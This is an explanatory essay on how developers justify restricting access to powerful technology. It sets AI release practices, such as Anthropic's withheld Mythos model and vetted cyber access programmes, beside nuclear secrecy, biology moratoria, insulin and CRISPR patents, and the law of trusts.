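# How developers justify restricting access to powerful technology

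## What does it mean for a developer to restrict a technology, and what reasons are given?

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it did not plan to release the model to the general public. It gave the model to selected organisations instead, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a tool as capable.

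An access restriction is any measure a developer takes to limit who can obtain, use, study or copy a technology. Business reasons are enough to explain most access restrictions, since a firm that has paid for an invention wants to earn from it. Some developers instead make a stewardship claim, which is a claim to control a technology on behalf of other people as well as themselves. Such claims are much older than AI. Physicists made them about nuclear fission, the discoverers of insulin about their patent, and AT&T about the American telephone network.

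Arguments over such claims often confuse whether a restriction is justified with why the developer made it. A company motivated by greed can still be right to withhold a dangerous technology, and sincere fear can lead a company to withhold a harmless one.

### The forms restriction takes

Secrecy is the simplest form of restriction. A developer tells nobody that a technology exists, or announces it and shares nothing more. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) cites Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher, which the public knew about but could not use.

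With a patent, the inventor publishes how the invention works, and in exchange the law lets the inventor stop others from making or selling it for a limited number of years. A licence attaches conditions to a copy that the user already holds. For example, Meta let people download its language model Llama 2 under a licence. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) notes that this licence barred commercial use by developers with over 700 million monthly users and forbade anyone to train other language models on Llama 2's output. Such terms constrain large companies with legal departments, but they do little against criminals, who have no reason to care about breaching a licence. The developer can also hardly trace breaches once the files are public.

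In a staged release, the developer puts the technology out in steps, pausing between them to watch for harm. OpenAI did this in 2019 with the language model GPT-2, publishing four sizes over nine months while it and outside partners studied the risks. Stability AI planned something similar for its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but the model leaked 12 days after the first step.

Hosted access means the model stays on the provider's computers. Users send requests through a website or a programming interface, and the provider can monitor their use and withdraw access. Most of the newer forms of restriction depend on this arrangement. Under vetted access, for example, only users approved by the developer or a government can use the model. In Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as it stood in October 2026, security professionals apply for one of three tiers by proving who they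 are, describing their work and attesting to their own security controls. Individuals can get only the tier named Defense Access, and Anthropic and the US government jointly review every new applicant for the highest tier. OpenAI runs a comparable scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, with a wider intake. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) cites OpenAI's description of thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams.

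A developer can also give everyone access but block certain uses. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public relative of Mythos, with protections that divert some high-risk cybersecurity and biology requests to an older model, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). An Anthropic manager told Axios that the company had set the filter conservatively and that it would also divert some legitimate security work.

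Finally, a provider can hide outputs by running the model for the user but showing only part of what it produces. The usual example is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, argue that publishing it might make a model easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring its safeguards). Publishing it would also give rivals a lot of useful training text.

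Kembery and colleagues describe any access arrangement as three choices: which part of a model to share, who may use it, and what they may do with it. A developer can limit what users see by hiding some outputs, limit who gets access by vetting people, and limit what they do by blocking some uses. Because a developer can tighten one of these limits while loosening another, "open" and "closed" describe real arrangements poorly.

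### From fully closed to fully open

Much of the vocabulary for restricting AI dates from 2022 and 2023. The first term, "structured access", appeared in early 2022 and means letting people use an AI system without giving them the system itself. The aim was to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading while still letting people use the safe ones. To do this, the developer has to limit how people use the system and stop them from escaping the limits by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Both are far easier when the system runs in the developer's cloud than on the user's own machine.

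Solaiman then set out a range of six levels, drawn from systems that developers had publicised between 2018 and 2022. In practice, the levels differ in how much the developer can still see and undo. A model's weights are the numbers set during training that determine how it turns a request into an answer. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a new purpose.

| Level | What outsiders get | What the developer can monitor | What the developer can take back |
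|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement | All use, since all use is internal | Everything |
| Staged release | A smaller or more limited version first | Depends on the form of each stage | The stages still to come |
| Hosted access | A website or app for querying the model | Requests and answers | One user's access, or everyone's |
| Cloud or API access | A programming interface, sometimes with fine-tuning | Requests, answers and fine-tuning data | The same, and it can cap the volume of use |
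| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Very little | Only what it has not yet published |
| Fully open | Weights, code, training data and documentation | Very little | Nothing |

The biggest step between these levels is from API access to download, because a downloadable model has open weights, meaning that its trained parameters are public and anyone can run it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists what the developer can then no longer do: detect and disrupt misuse, improve the safeguards as people find holes in them, control who the users are, or withdraw the model. Websites that host the files can delete them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a real barrier to casual misusers, but anyone who kept a copy can post it again. The safeguards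 may also be easy to remove. Seger and colleagues point out that a user could switch off Stable Diffusion's safety filter by deleting a single line of code.

Restrictions on who can download a model's weights are also much weaker than restrictions on who can use a model hosted on a server. Meta gave researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model case by case in 2023, and within about a week somebody had leaked them to the public. By contrast, the provider of a hosted model can switch it off for everyone overnight. On June 12, 2026, the White House directed that no foreign national, inside or outside the United States, use Anthropic's models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both for all users, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Anyone who can give the developer orders therefore shares the power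 to withdraw a model.

A model's position on the range only partly determines how many people can use it. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated that running Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which anyone could download, required at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors, even at reduced precision. People without that money could get more use out of a closed model with a cheap subscription and a good interface, as could people with bad intentions and no technical skill.

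### Four premises

A stewardship claim sounds like a single assertion, but it contains four, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Release would cause serious harm.
2. Restriction would prevent that harm.
3. This developer has the right to decide.
4. The developer acts for others and not only for itself.

A company might guard a model perfectly, with full legal authority and good motives, even though the model is no more dangerous than what people already have. Whether harm justifies the restriction depends on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what is already possible with substitutes, meaning other technologies that give a user the same capability. Marginal risk is hard to estimate, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of releases, each adding an acceptable amount of risk, can add up to a large one. Restriction can also cause harm, because many of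 these capabilities are dual-use, which means useful for both protection and harm. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that a model's ability to hack, by finding and exploiting flaws without human help, is a reason for governments to restrict it, but that allied defenders need the same ability. An estimate of the harm from release should therefore be weighed against the harm from defenders going without the model.

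Restriction can fail to prevent a real harm because the model may leak, as Stable Diffusion and LLaMA did, or a substitute may become available. In mid-2026 AISI found that the best open-weight models performed about as well at hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that pattern holds, withholding a model mostly delays the harm. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that policies aimed only at restricting open weights may reduce visibility without lowering risk proportionately.

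Restricting access can still give defenders useful time. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared the large US firms that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian technology firms that did not. The firms with access more than doubled the number of software flaws they disclosed. Relative to Chinese firms, the share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, although the number exploited did not change. This is good evidence that the chosen defenders used their head start, but much weaker evidence that keeping everyone else out prevented attacks, because the study has no comparison group that experienced a general release.

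Even if the danger is real and the restriction works, the developer may not be the right party to impose it. Anthropic's staff may understand their model better than anyone, but that expertise doesn't necessarily qualify them to choose which banks, hospitals and countries get protected first. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* raises the worry that a fully closed model makes defence depend on "a vendor's private allocation decisions". Anthropic partly conceded the point in its April announcement, writing that an independent body spanning the public and private sectors might eventually be the best home for such work.

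A developer's claim to be acting for others can be false even when the rest of its justification is true. For example, a company might keep its model's weights secret only to protect its income, even though the model is dangerous, the secrecy keeps it from criminals, and the law entitles the company to keep the weights secret. If the company says it is doing this for public safety, that reason is a pretext, meaning a stated reason that is not the real one. Exposing the pretext would be a good reason to trust the company less in future, but not a reason to publish the weights.

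The wording "not only for itself" is deliberately weak and lets the developer profit. Trust law is much stricter, requiring a trustee to control something for the good of another person, the beneficiary. The weak wording still commits the developer to restricting less, or differently, when other people's interests require it.

### Reasons and rewards

Developers mostly justify restrictions by citing misuse, the need to give defenders time, immature safeguards and the pace of competition. Anthropic gave the first three reasons in April 2026, saying that attackers could use the model to attack the world's software, that defenders needed to act before similar models spread, and that the company did not yet have safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs.

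A developer can give these reasons together in one announcement, but they imply different conditions for ending the restriction. A defender-first window, a period in which selected defenders have a technology before the public does, should close when the defenders have made their repairs or when attackers get a substitute. A restriction based on immature safeguards should end when the safeguards work, and Anthropic said it would try out new ones on a less dangerous model first. Fear of misuse alone doesn't imply an end date. A developer that gives all three reasons but no conditions for ending the restriction therefore keeps a lot of discretion over when to lift it.

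Competition is the hardest reason to assess. Publishing weights or methods helps a developer's rivals catch up, so a developer that thinks the whole field is moving too fast might withhold them to slow the race. Outsiders cannot distinguish this from withholding them to win. In its April announcement, Anthropic applied the argument for winning to countries, saying that the US and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology".

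The same restrictions bring commercial benefits. Hosted access produces revenue because people who cannot copy a model have to keep paying to use it. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage to the Mythos programme, after which participants would pay $25 for every million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced. Limiting access also makes it more valuable, and Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for it. Secrecy keeps rivals from copying, and Solaiman lists competition and intellectual property alongside misuse as reasons why developers withhold training code and technical details. Developers also gain prestige when they warn that a model is too dangerous to release, because they are telling customers and investors how capable it is. Claims of openness can be good for a company's image too. Seger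 and colleagues note that "open" sounds flattering and that some companies use the word to market proprietary products.

A single rule can serve both safety and profit. Organisations that Anthropic has approved for its Cyber Verification Program may use the model on their own code, but as of October 2026 they could not yet sell products built on it, such as a scanner that customers run themselves. The rule stops an unvetted customer from reaching a powerful hacking tool through a reseller. It also gives Anthropic control over which security companies can enter a new market, and when. The rule has both effects, whatever Anthropic's staff intended.

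Commercial and safety reasons for restricting AI usually coincide. In 2023, Seger and colleagues attributed the closing of leading models to both competitive concerns and worries about misuse. A commercial benefit is therefore weak evidence of a developer's motive. A company that sincerely feared its own model would probably choose hosted access, as would a company that cared only about revenue, and both would charge customers in the same way.

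## Where did the claim to hold dangerous knowledge in trust come from?

The idea that discoverers should decide which of their discoveries the public may have is about four centuries old. In *The New Atlantis* (1627), Francis Bacon imagined an island with a college of 36 scholars called Salomon's House. They tour the island's cities and announce whichever useful inventions they see fit. They also meet to decide which inventions to hold back, swear to keep those secret, and keep some of them even from the state. The commentary *The New Atlantis of Francis Bacon* interprets this secrecy as a way to withhold what might do harm. Bacon himself says only that the scholars conceal what they think fit to conceal, and he mentions nobody who could overrule them.

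Physicists faced the same choice in earnest in the 1930s, and their letters, telegrams and memoirs record how they argued about it.

### A secret patent

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, left Germany in 1933, soon after Hitler took power. In London that September, he thought of a way to release the energy inside atoms. If some element gave off two neutrons (uncharged particles from the nucleus) each time it absorbed one, every reaction could set off two more, and a large enough mass of the element would sustain a chain reaction. Szilard did not know whether any element would do this, but he had read a novel by H. G. Wells in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities, and he took the danger seriously.

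In 1934 Leo Szilard applied for a British patent on the nuclear chain reaction. British law let inventors assign weapons patents to the Crown and ask that they be kept secret instead of published. In *Reminiscences* (1968), Szilard said he saw no other way to stop the idea from becoming public. The War Office rejected his offer in October 1935, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, and the Admiralty accepted it the following February. Szilard took no payment, but leading British physicists still suspected him of wanting money, as Spencer Weart found in *Scientists with a secret* (1976).

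The historian Alex Wellerstein gives a different reason for the patent. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (Katja Grace, 2014), he said Szilard never expected it to stop German scientists and mainly wanted British officials to take an interest and pay for experiments. Szilard probably wanted both secrecy and official support. In 1935 he proposed to the head of physics at Oxford that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other, so he did not make up the secrecy motive late in life.

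The patent the Admiralty kept secret contained very little worth guarding. On his blog, Restricted Data, Wellerstein argues that it described neither a bomb nor a workable reactor, and that it relied on particles nobody had shown to exist. The patent stayed secret until September 28, 1949, five days after the US government announced the first Soviet atomic test.

### The campaign to stop publication

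In December 1938 chemists in Berlin discovered fission, in which uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. Szilard, by now in New York, realised that the splitting atoms might release more neutrons, which would make uranium the element he had been looking for. He set out to keep any evidence of this from German scientists.

Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, responded to this plan with "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility, with a chance of about 10 per cent. His colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote if it is the chance of dying. According to Szilard's account in *The Intellectual Migration*, both he and Fermi wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and preparing for it.

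By mid-March 1939 both men had detected the neutrons. German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia on March 15. The Columbia physicists sent their papers to *Physical Review* the next day, but Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then pressed Fermi to withhold them. Fermi believed publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and arranged for the journal to delay the papers.

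Szilard's circle then proposed a scheme to physicists abroad. Physicists would keep submitting papers to journals, so that the submission date would prove who had made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them until it was clear that no harm would follow. Meanwhile, the authors would send their manuscripts to cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised support, as did a group in Washington working on the same problem. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but he agreed to take part too.

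That left Frédéric Joliot's laboratory in Paris. Szilard had written to Joliot in February that he might later cable a request for secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and Fermi didn't mention secrecy in a letter he sent two days after Szilard's, so Joliot's team published its own detection of the neutrons in March. When the request came at the end of that month, Joliot cabled back that he would go on publishing.

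Weart drew on both sides' papers and on interviews, and found several reasons for the refusal. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. He also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact whose only visible backers were two refugees on the fringe of Columbia's physics department. If others published first, his team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. The team thought bombs were many years away, and expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. An American news service had also wrongly reported that the Washington group had already announced the French result, so the result no longer seemed secret. Joliot always strongly opposed the development of nuclear weapons, according to Physics Today's *France's Oppenheimer*, so he did not refuse out of indifference to them.

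The Columbia physicists then published too. On April 22 the French team estimated that each fission released between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5), which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official nuclear research began in both countries.

Voluntary secrecy succeeded a year later. When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. This ended what a member of the French team, in an interview published by the Atomic Heritage Foundation, called "collaboration by publication". The United States was still neutral, and its government's only step was an admiral's suggestion in April 1940 that the physicists might censor themselves. Szilard had already asked *Physical Review* to hold back his own paper on how to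 build a reactor. He also used the paper to press the government to act. Albert Einstein wrote a letter, which an intermediary forwarded to President Roosevelt, warning that the paper would appear in print unless somebody held it up.

In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit became chairman of a National Academy of Sciences subcommittee on uranium. On his own initiative, he asked journal editors to send him every paper on fission before printing it. Within weeks, and without any government involvement, his committee was holding back all the sensitive ones. Breit told editors he expected the papers to appear eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. One editor forwarded a group of them for publication in March 1946, according to APS News (2024).

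Physicists accepted Breit's scheme after many had refused a similar one from Szilard, partly because German troops were by then overrunning France. Breit also wrote as the head of an official committee, whereas Szilard in 1939 had no job or home. Weart thinks the French might have found Szilard's scheme more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them about it.

The best evidence that withholding results did any good concerns carbon. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing them, and in spring 1940 Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs almost none. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, but the head of the department persuaded him to withhold it. German physicists measured carbon later that year and got the answer wrong. They switched to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never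 obtained enough of it. Weart writes that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Secrecy could work here because the figure was a single, hard-to-measure number that nobody had published, whereas the general idea of a chain reaction was already in the newspapers.

### Trustees of a new force

As the American government took over uranium research, it also took control of the secrecy around it. In his interview with Grace, Wellerstein describes a gradual change between 1939 and 1943, from self-censorship by individuals to censorship by journals, then by civilian officials, and finally by the army.

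The public heard the reasons for secrecy only after the bombing of Hiroshima. On August 6, 1945, President Harry Truman said in *A Statement by the President of the United States* that his country did not normally withhold scientific knowledge but would keep the production processes secret for the time being. He gave a fuller justification on August 9, the day of the Nagasaki bombing, in his *Radio Report to the American People on the Potsdam Conference* (1945). He called the bomb "too dangerous to be loose in a lawless world" and said that Britain, Canada and the United States would keep the secret until there were means to control it. He then said, "We must constitute ourselves trustees of this new force", in order to prevent its misuse and turn it to the service of mankind.

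Truman's speech contains all four premises of a stewardship claim, but it offers the least support for the developer's right to decide. Americans were to appoint themselves trustees, and the rest of mankind, as beneficiary, had no say. In the same speech, Truman promised to keep using the bomb until Japan surrendered. Unlike Bacon's scholars, however, he named a condition for ending the secrecy.

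The condition had become vaguer by October 27, when Truman spoke to a crowd in New York's Central Park. Time's *The Presidency* quotes him as calling American possession of the bomb "a sacred trust" and saying that the thoughtful people of the world knew the country would not violate it. He hoped that international cooperation would one day allow nations to outlaw atomic weapons. The Covenant of the League of Nations had used the same phrase in 1919 for the duty of the states that governed former German and Ottoman territories. It required those states to report to the League every year, but Truman did not offer to report to anyone.

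### The case for giving up the monopoly

Some of the scientists who built the bomb had argued against a lasting monopoly before Truman spoke. The best-known statement is the *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945) from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, usually called the Franck Report after the committee's chairman, James Franck. The report argued in June 1945 that the United States could keep the bomb to itself for a few years at most, because foreign scientists already knew the basic facts, and that an arms race would follow without international control. The committee therefore wanted the bomb demonstrated before any use on a city, as Wellerstein (2012) describes in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*. The report also anticipated the weakness in Truman's claim, warning that a country that secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it would find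 it hard to persuade others to trust its wish to abolish such weapons. Officials were angry enough to ink out some sentences in every copy, according to the notes to a transcription titled *The Franck Report* (1945).

Szilard had tried to make a similar case in person. OSTI's *Leo Szilard* recounts that in January 1944 he had urged the government to hurry, because he thought the public would not accept the sacrifices peace required unless it saw the bomb used. By spring 1945, with Germany nearly beaten, he wanted delay and international controls. Truman's office sent him to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. When Szilard warned that the Soviet Union might soon become an atomic power, Byrnes replied that General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, had told him there was no uranium in Russia. Szilard answered that such a large territory very likely had low-grade ore.

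In 1944 Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, while an agreement was still possible. He thought no system of control could work unless each country could see what the others were doing, so he saw openness as a form of protection. That September, Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to keep the project secret and to look into Bohr's activities. Bohr made the case again in an open letter to the United Nations in 1950.

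Government officials doubted the monopoly too. Vannevar Bush, who had run wartime research, wrote to Truman in September 1945 that the real secret lay in manufacturing and construction details, and that sharing the science would give little away. He argued that the Soviet Union would learn the science by spying anyway, and that to hide it from the Soviets, the government would also have to hide it from most American scientists. Bush did not think the monopoly was much use in negotiations either. To those who said that sharing meant giving away "the gun on our hip", he replied that the gun had no powder in it, because the United States could not draw it and everyone knew that.

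The most detailed plan for handing over control was the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which a board of advisers including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote for the State Department. The board thought inspectors could never police nuclear plants that belonged to rival governments, so it proposed an international authority that would own or manage the world's uranium mines and every plant able to make bomb material, and would license the safer uses to nations. Any country that started its own mine or enrichment plant would be visibly breaking the rules, and others would have time to react. The United States would pass its knowledge and plants to the authority in stages.

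Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a changed version to the United Nations that June. He added punishments for violators that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted bombs banned and existing ones destroyed before controls were set up, and it would not give up its veto. A United Nations commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not succeed without Soviet consent.

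Each side was asking the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and abandoned its own bomb while the Americans still had theirs. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have disarmed relying only on a promise. A better offer probably would not have worked, since Stalin had ordered a crash bomb programme in August 1945. Meanwhile, in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress had strictly limited the sharing of nuclear information with any other country, including Britain and Canada, which Truman had named a year earlier as fellow holders of the secret.

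### What secrecy bought

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, ending the American monopoly after four years. That was close to the Franck Report's estimate and far from Byrnes's.

Secrecy accounts for only part of those four years. The bomb the Soviets tested closely copied the Nagasaki design, which spies inside the American project had passed on. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that without intelligence from spies the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952. If he is right, tighter secrecy would have delayed the Soviet bomb by another two or three years. Much of the actual delay had causes that secrecy does not affect, mainly the time it took to find uranium and build the plants.

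People without spies could also work out a good deal about the bomb. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* recounts how physicists at the University of Pennsylvania held seminars in 1945 and 1946 that started from the government's official report on the bomb. The physicists used their own knowledge to extend the report into areas that officials wanted closed, then compiled the results into a book.

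Secrecy had also delayed the project. Szilard recalled that Harold Urey, a chemist at Columbia, was under orders not to talk to him or Fermi about separating large amounts of uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosion. Neither group could combine the findings and tell the government that a bomb was practical. British scientists, who worked under looser rules, eventually did. Szilard resented the restrictions, so his account may be a little one-sided, but Wellerstein also credits the British with the turning point in the American programme.

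The wartime secrecy system became permanent, although Wellerstein says the people who set it up thought of it as temporary and even military planners expected most of it to end shortly after the war. Officials had also looked at other means of control. Wellerstein's *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb* describes an attempt to secure a patent monopoly over the whole field of atomic energy. International control was a common idea in the early postwar years, even among military men, but people dropped it as relations with the Soviet Union worsened, and the secrecy that was supposed to last only until international control was in place remained.

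### Biologists restrict themselves

By the early 1970s biologists could join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University had planned to insert genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking laboratories everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would join bacterial DNA to DNA from animal viruses. Laboratories appear to have complied.

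The moratorium ended seven months later at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, where about 150 people, most of them biologists, replaced it with precautions that called for stronger containment in riskier experiments. The precautions included using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded, and it loosened them over the following years as the feared accidents did not occur.

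Berg asked for much less than Szilard had. He wanted colleagues to delay a few experiments until a meeting. Nobody had to keep a secret or worry about helping an enemy. But the experts were still ruling on their own work, and the organisers kept biological weapons and wider ethical questions off the agenda. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, decided that Harvard and MIT should not settle the matter alone, so it held public hearings and halted the riskier experiments for several months. Two signers of the 1974 letter, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had invented the technique, and Stanford applied for a patent on it that November, while the moratorium was in force. The licences eventually brought in about $250 million. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The moratorium briefly limited the signers' own work as well as everyone else's, so these interests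 don't make it a pretext, but it did protect the field's reputation.

In the second biological case, an outside board considered what should be published. In 2011 teams under Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, unanimously recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* print the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. Scientists and health agencies with a genuine need would get the full versions, but there was no system for vetting them and giving them access.

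In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. In February experts convened by the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The advisory board met again in late March, read revised versions of the papers and reversed its decision. It backed publishing Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6, and both appeared that spring.

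The board's members had learned that Fouchier's virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air, which made it less frightening than they had thought. They had also heard that the mutations might help health agencies spot dangerous strains in the wild. Officials had found no practical, lawful way to give the details to some foreign scientists and not to others. Only the first two points concern whether publication was safe. One dissenter, Michael Osterholm, complained that the organisers had set up the March meeting to produce the result they wanted. Even so, unlike with the atomic secrets, outsiders could see who had decided, how they had voted and what they had changed their minds about.

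### A trust meant to widen access

The discoverers of insulin wanted to keep control of their invention so that more people could have it, the opposite of Szilard's reason. A team at the University of Toronto first treated a diabetic patient with it in January 1922. Frederick Banting, a doctor, was at first reluctant to put his name on a patent for a medicine. But if the university did not patent the extract, somebody else might, and could then stop others from making it. Banting, Charles Best and James Collip therefore sold the patent rights to the university for a dollar each. In a letter to its president, the discoverers explained that once they had published the method, anyone could make the extract, but "no one could secure a profitable monopoly".

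The patent also gave Toronto a way to police quality. Early batches varied widely in strength, and too much insulin can kill. The university's insulin committee made manufacturers submit samples for testing as a condition of their licences. The committee needed a firm that could quickly learn to produce insulin in bulk, so it gave the American drug company Eli Lilly a year of exclusive rights in the United States before licensing competitors. Royalties from the licences paid for research.

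This arrangement gave Lilly a commercial head start. Toronto also could not guarantee fair prices. In 1941, after the main American patent had expired, the US government indicted Lilly and two other makers for price fixing. Still, Toronto used its control to bring in more producers and make the product safer.

The Broad Institute, a research centre founded by MIT and Harvard, has used patents to forbid particular uses of a technology. It holds important patents on CRISPR, a technique for editing genes. In 2016 it licensed CRISPR to the seed company Monsanto for use in farming, but ruled out three uses: gene drives, which spread an altered gene through a wild population; seeds that grow into sterile plants, which would force farmers to buy new seed every year; and tobacco for smoking. The institute's licensing policy also bars editing human embryos to start a pregnancy.

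Monsanto could have made money from sterile seeds, so the rule against them restrained the licensee for the sake of farmers. But the Broad still earns money from its licences, and it gave exclusive rights for human treatments to a company co-founded by one of its scientists. Patent terms also bind only the people who accept a licence. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui needed nothing from the Broad to edit human embryos with CRISPR, and in 2018 he announced the birth of twins from them.

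### What differs across the cases

| Case | Who chose the guardian | What the guardian gained | How control was to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1940 | Breit, through a scientific committee | Nothing obvious | Later publication, which followed in 1946 |
| US atomic secrets, 1945 | The US government chose itself | Military advantage | International control, which never came |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | The researchers chose themselves | Trust in the field | A conference, seven months later |
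| H5N1 papers, 2011 | The US government | Nothing obvious | No date; the board reversed itself in about three months |
| Insulin, 1922 | The discoverers chose their university | Royalties for research | Licences for competitors, then patent expiry |
| Gene-editing licences, 2016 | The Broad, as patent owner | Licence income | Patent expiry |

People who claim to hold dangerous knowledge in trust often appoint themselves, but this does not predict much about whether they will later give up control. The recombinant DNA researchers and the American government both appointed themselves, yet the researchers ended their moratorium on schedule and the government never gave up control. Whether the holder profits is no better a predictor. The University of Toronto collected royalties and still widened access, whereas Szilard gave his patent away, which led to 13 years of secrecy over a document with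 no military use.

A more informative comparison is how each kind of control was supposed to end. Berg's group tied its moratorium to a meeting, and patents expire by law whether or not the owner is ready. Truman tied American secrecy to an agreement on international control, which either the United States or the Soviet Union could prevent by refusing the other's terms.

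## What makes someone a trustee and not simply an owner?

An owner can keep a thing, sell it or lock it away for any reason. A trustee may have the same legal title, but has to use the thing for somebody else's benefit and can be taken to court for failing to. When Truman called the bomb a "sacred trust", he claimed the status of a trustee but accepted few of the obligations. Those obligations are specific, and most are centuries old.

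### How a trust works

In a trust, the settlor supplies the property, and the trustee holds and manages it for the beneficiary. Suppose a woman transfers a house to her brother on trust, so that he can let it and spend the rent on her daughter's education. The brother becomes the legal owner, signs the leases and collects the rent. If he spends the rent on himself, the daughter can sue him, even though she never owned the house or made any agreement with him.

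Most American states have adopted some version of the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute from 2000. The Code requires the person creating a trust to intend to do so and to put some property into it, and the trustee must have duties to perform. A private trust also needs a definite beneficiary, meaning someone a court can identify now or later, so "mankind" would not qualify. A charitable trust can instead serve a purpose such as health, education or anything else that benefits the community, and the state's attorney general can go to court to enforce it.

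An owner can also create a trust alone, by declaring that they now hold a particular piece of property as trustee. Trustees can therefore appoint themselves, but the declaration is legally binding, and they can no longer use the property for their own ends. A company that announces it is withholding a model to protect the public has almost certainly not created a trust in this sense, because it has not given up its right to profit from the model.

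A trustee's main duties include loyalty, care and impartiality. Loyalty means running the trust "solely in the interests of the beneficiaries". Care means acting as a prudent person would and using any special expertise the trustee has. Impartiality means treating multiple beneficiaries fairly in light of the trust's purpose, though not necessarily equally. Benthall and Shekman (2023) explain in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* that trustees must not let self-interest or favouritism affect how they balance the beneficiaries' interests.

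The duty to account requires a trustee to keep beneficiaries reasonably informed and to answer their requests. A settlor can remove most duties from a trust, but not the obligation to act in good faith or certain parts of the duty to inform. Information matters because, according to the drafters' comments, beneficiaries who do not know what the trustee is doing cannot protect themselves, and the trustee's silence may hide worse breaches.

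### Why a trustee may not profit even when nobody loses

The strict version of the loyalty rule goes back to Keech v Sandford, an English case of 1726. According to the law report in judy.legal's *Keech v. Sanford*, a man held a lease on the profits of a market and left it to a trustee for the benefit of a child. Before the lease ran out, the trustee asked the landlord to renew it for the child. The landlord refused because there were no goods on the premises to seize if the rent went unpaid, and a child could not make a binding promise to pay. The trustee then took the new lease for himself.

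The trustee had proved that the landlord refused to renew the lease for the child, so the child lost nothing when the trustee took it for himself. The Lord Chancellor did not find any fraud, but he still ordered the trustee to hand over the lease and all the profits since the renewal. He admitted it might seem hard that the trustee was "the only person of all mankind who might not have the lease". But he thought that if trustees could take a lease whenever a landlord refused to renew it for the beneficiary, very few leases would be renewed for beneficiaries.

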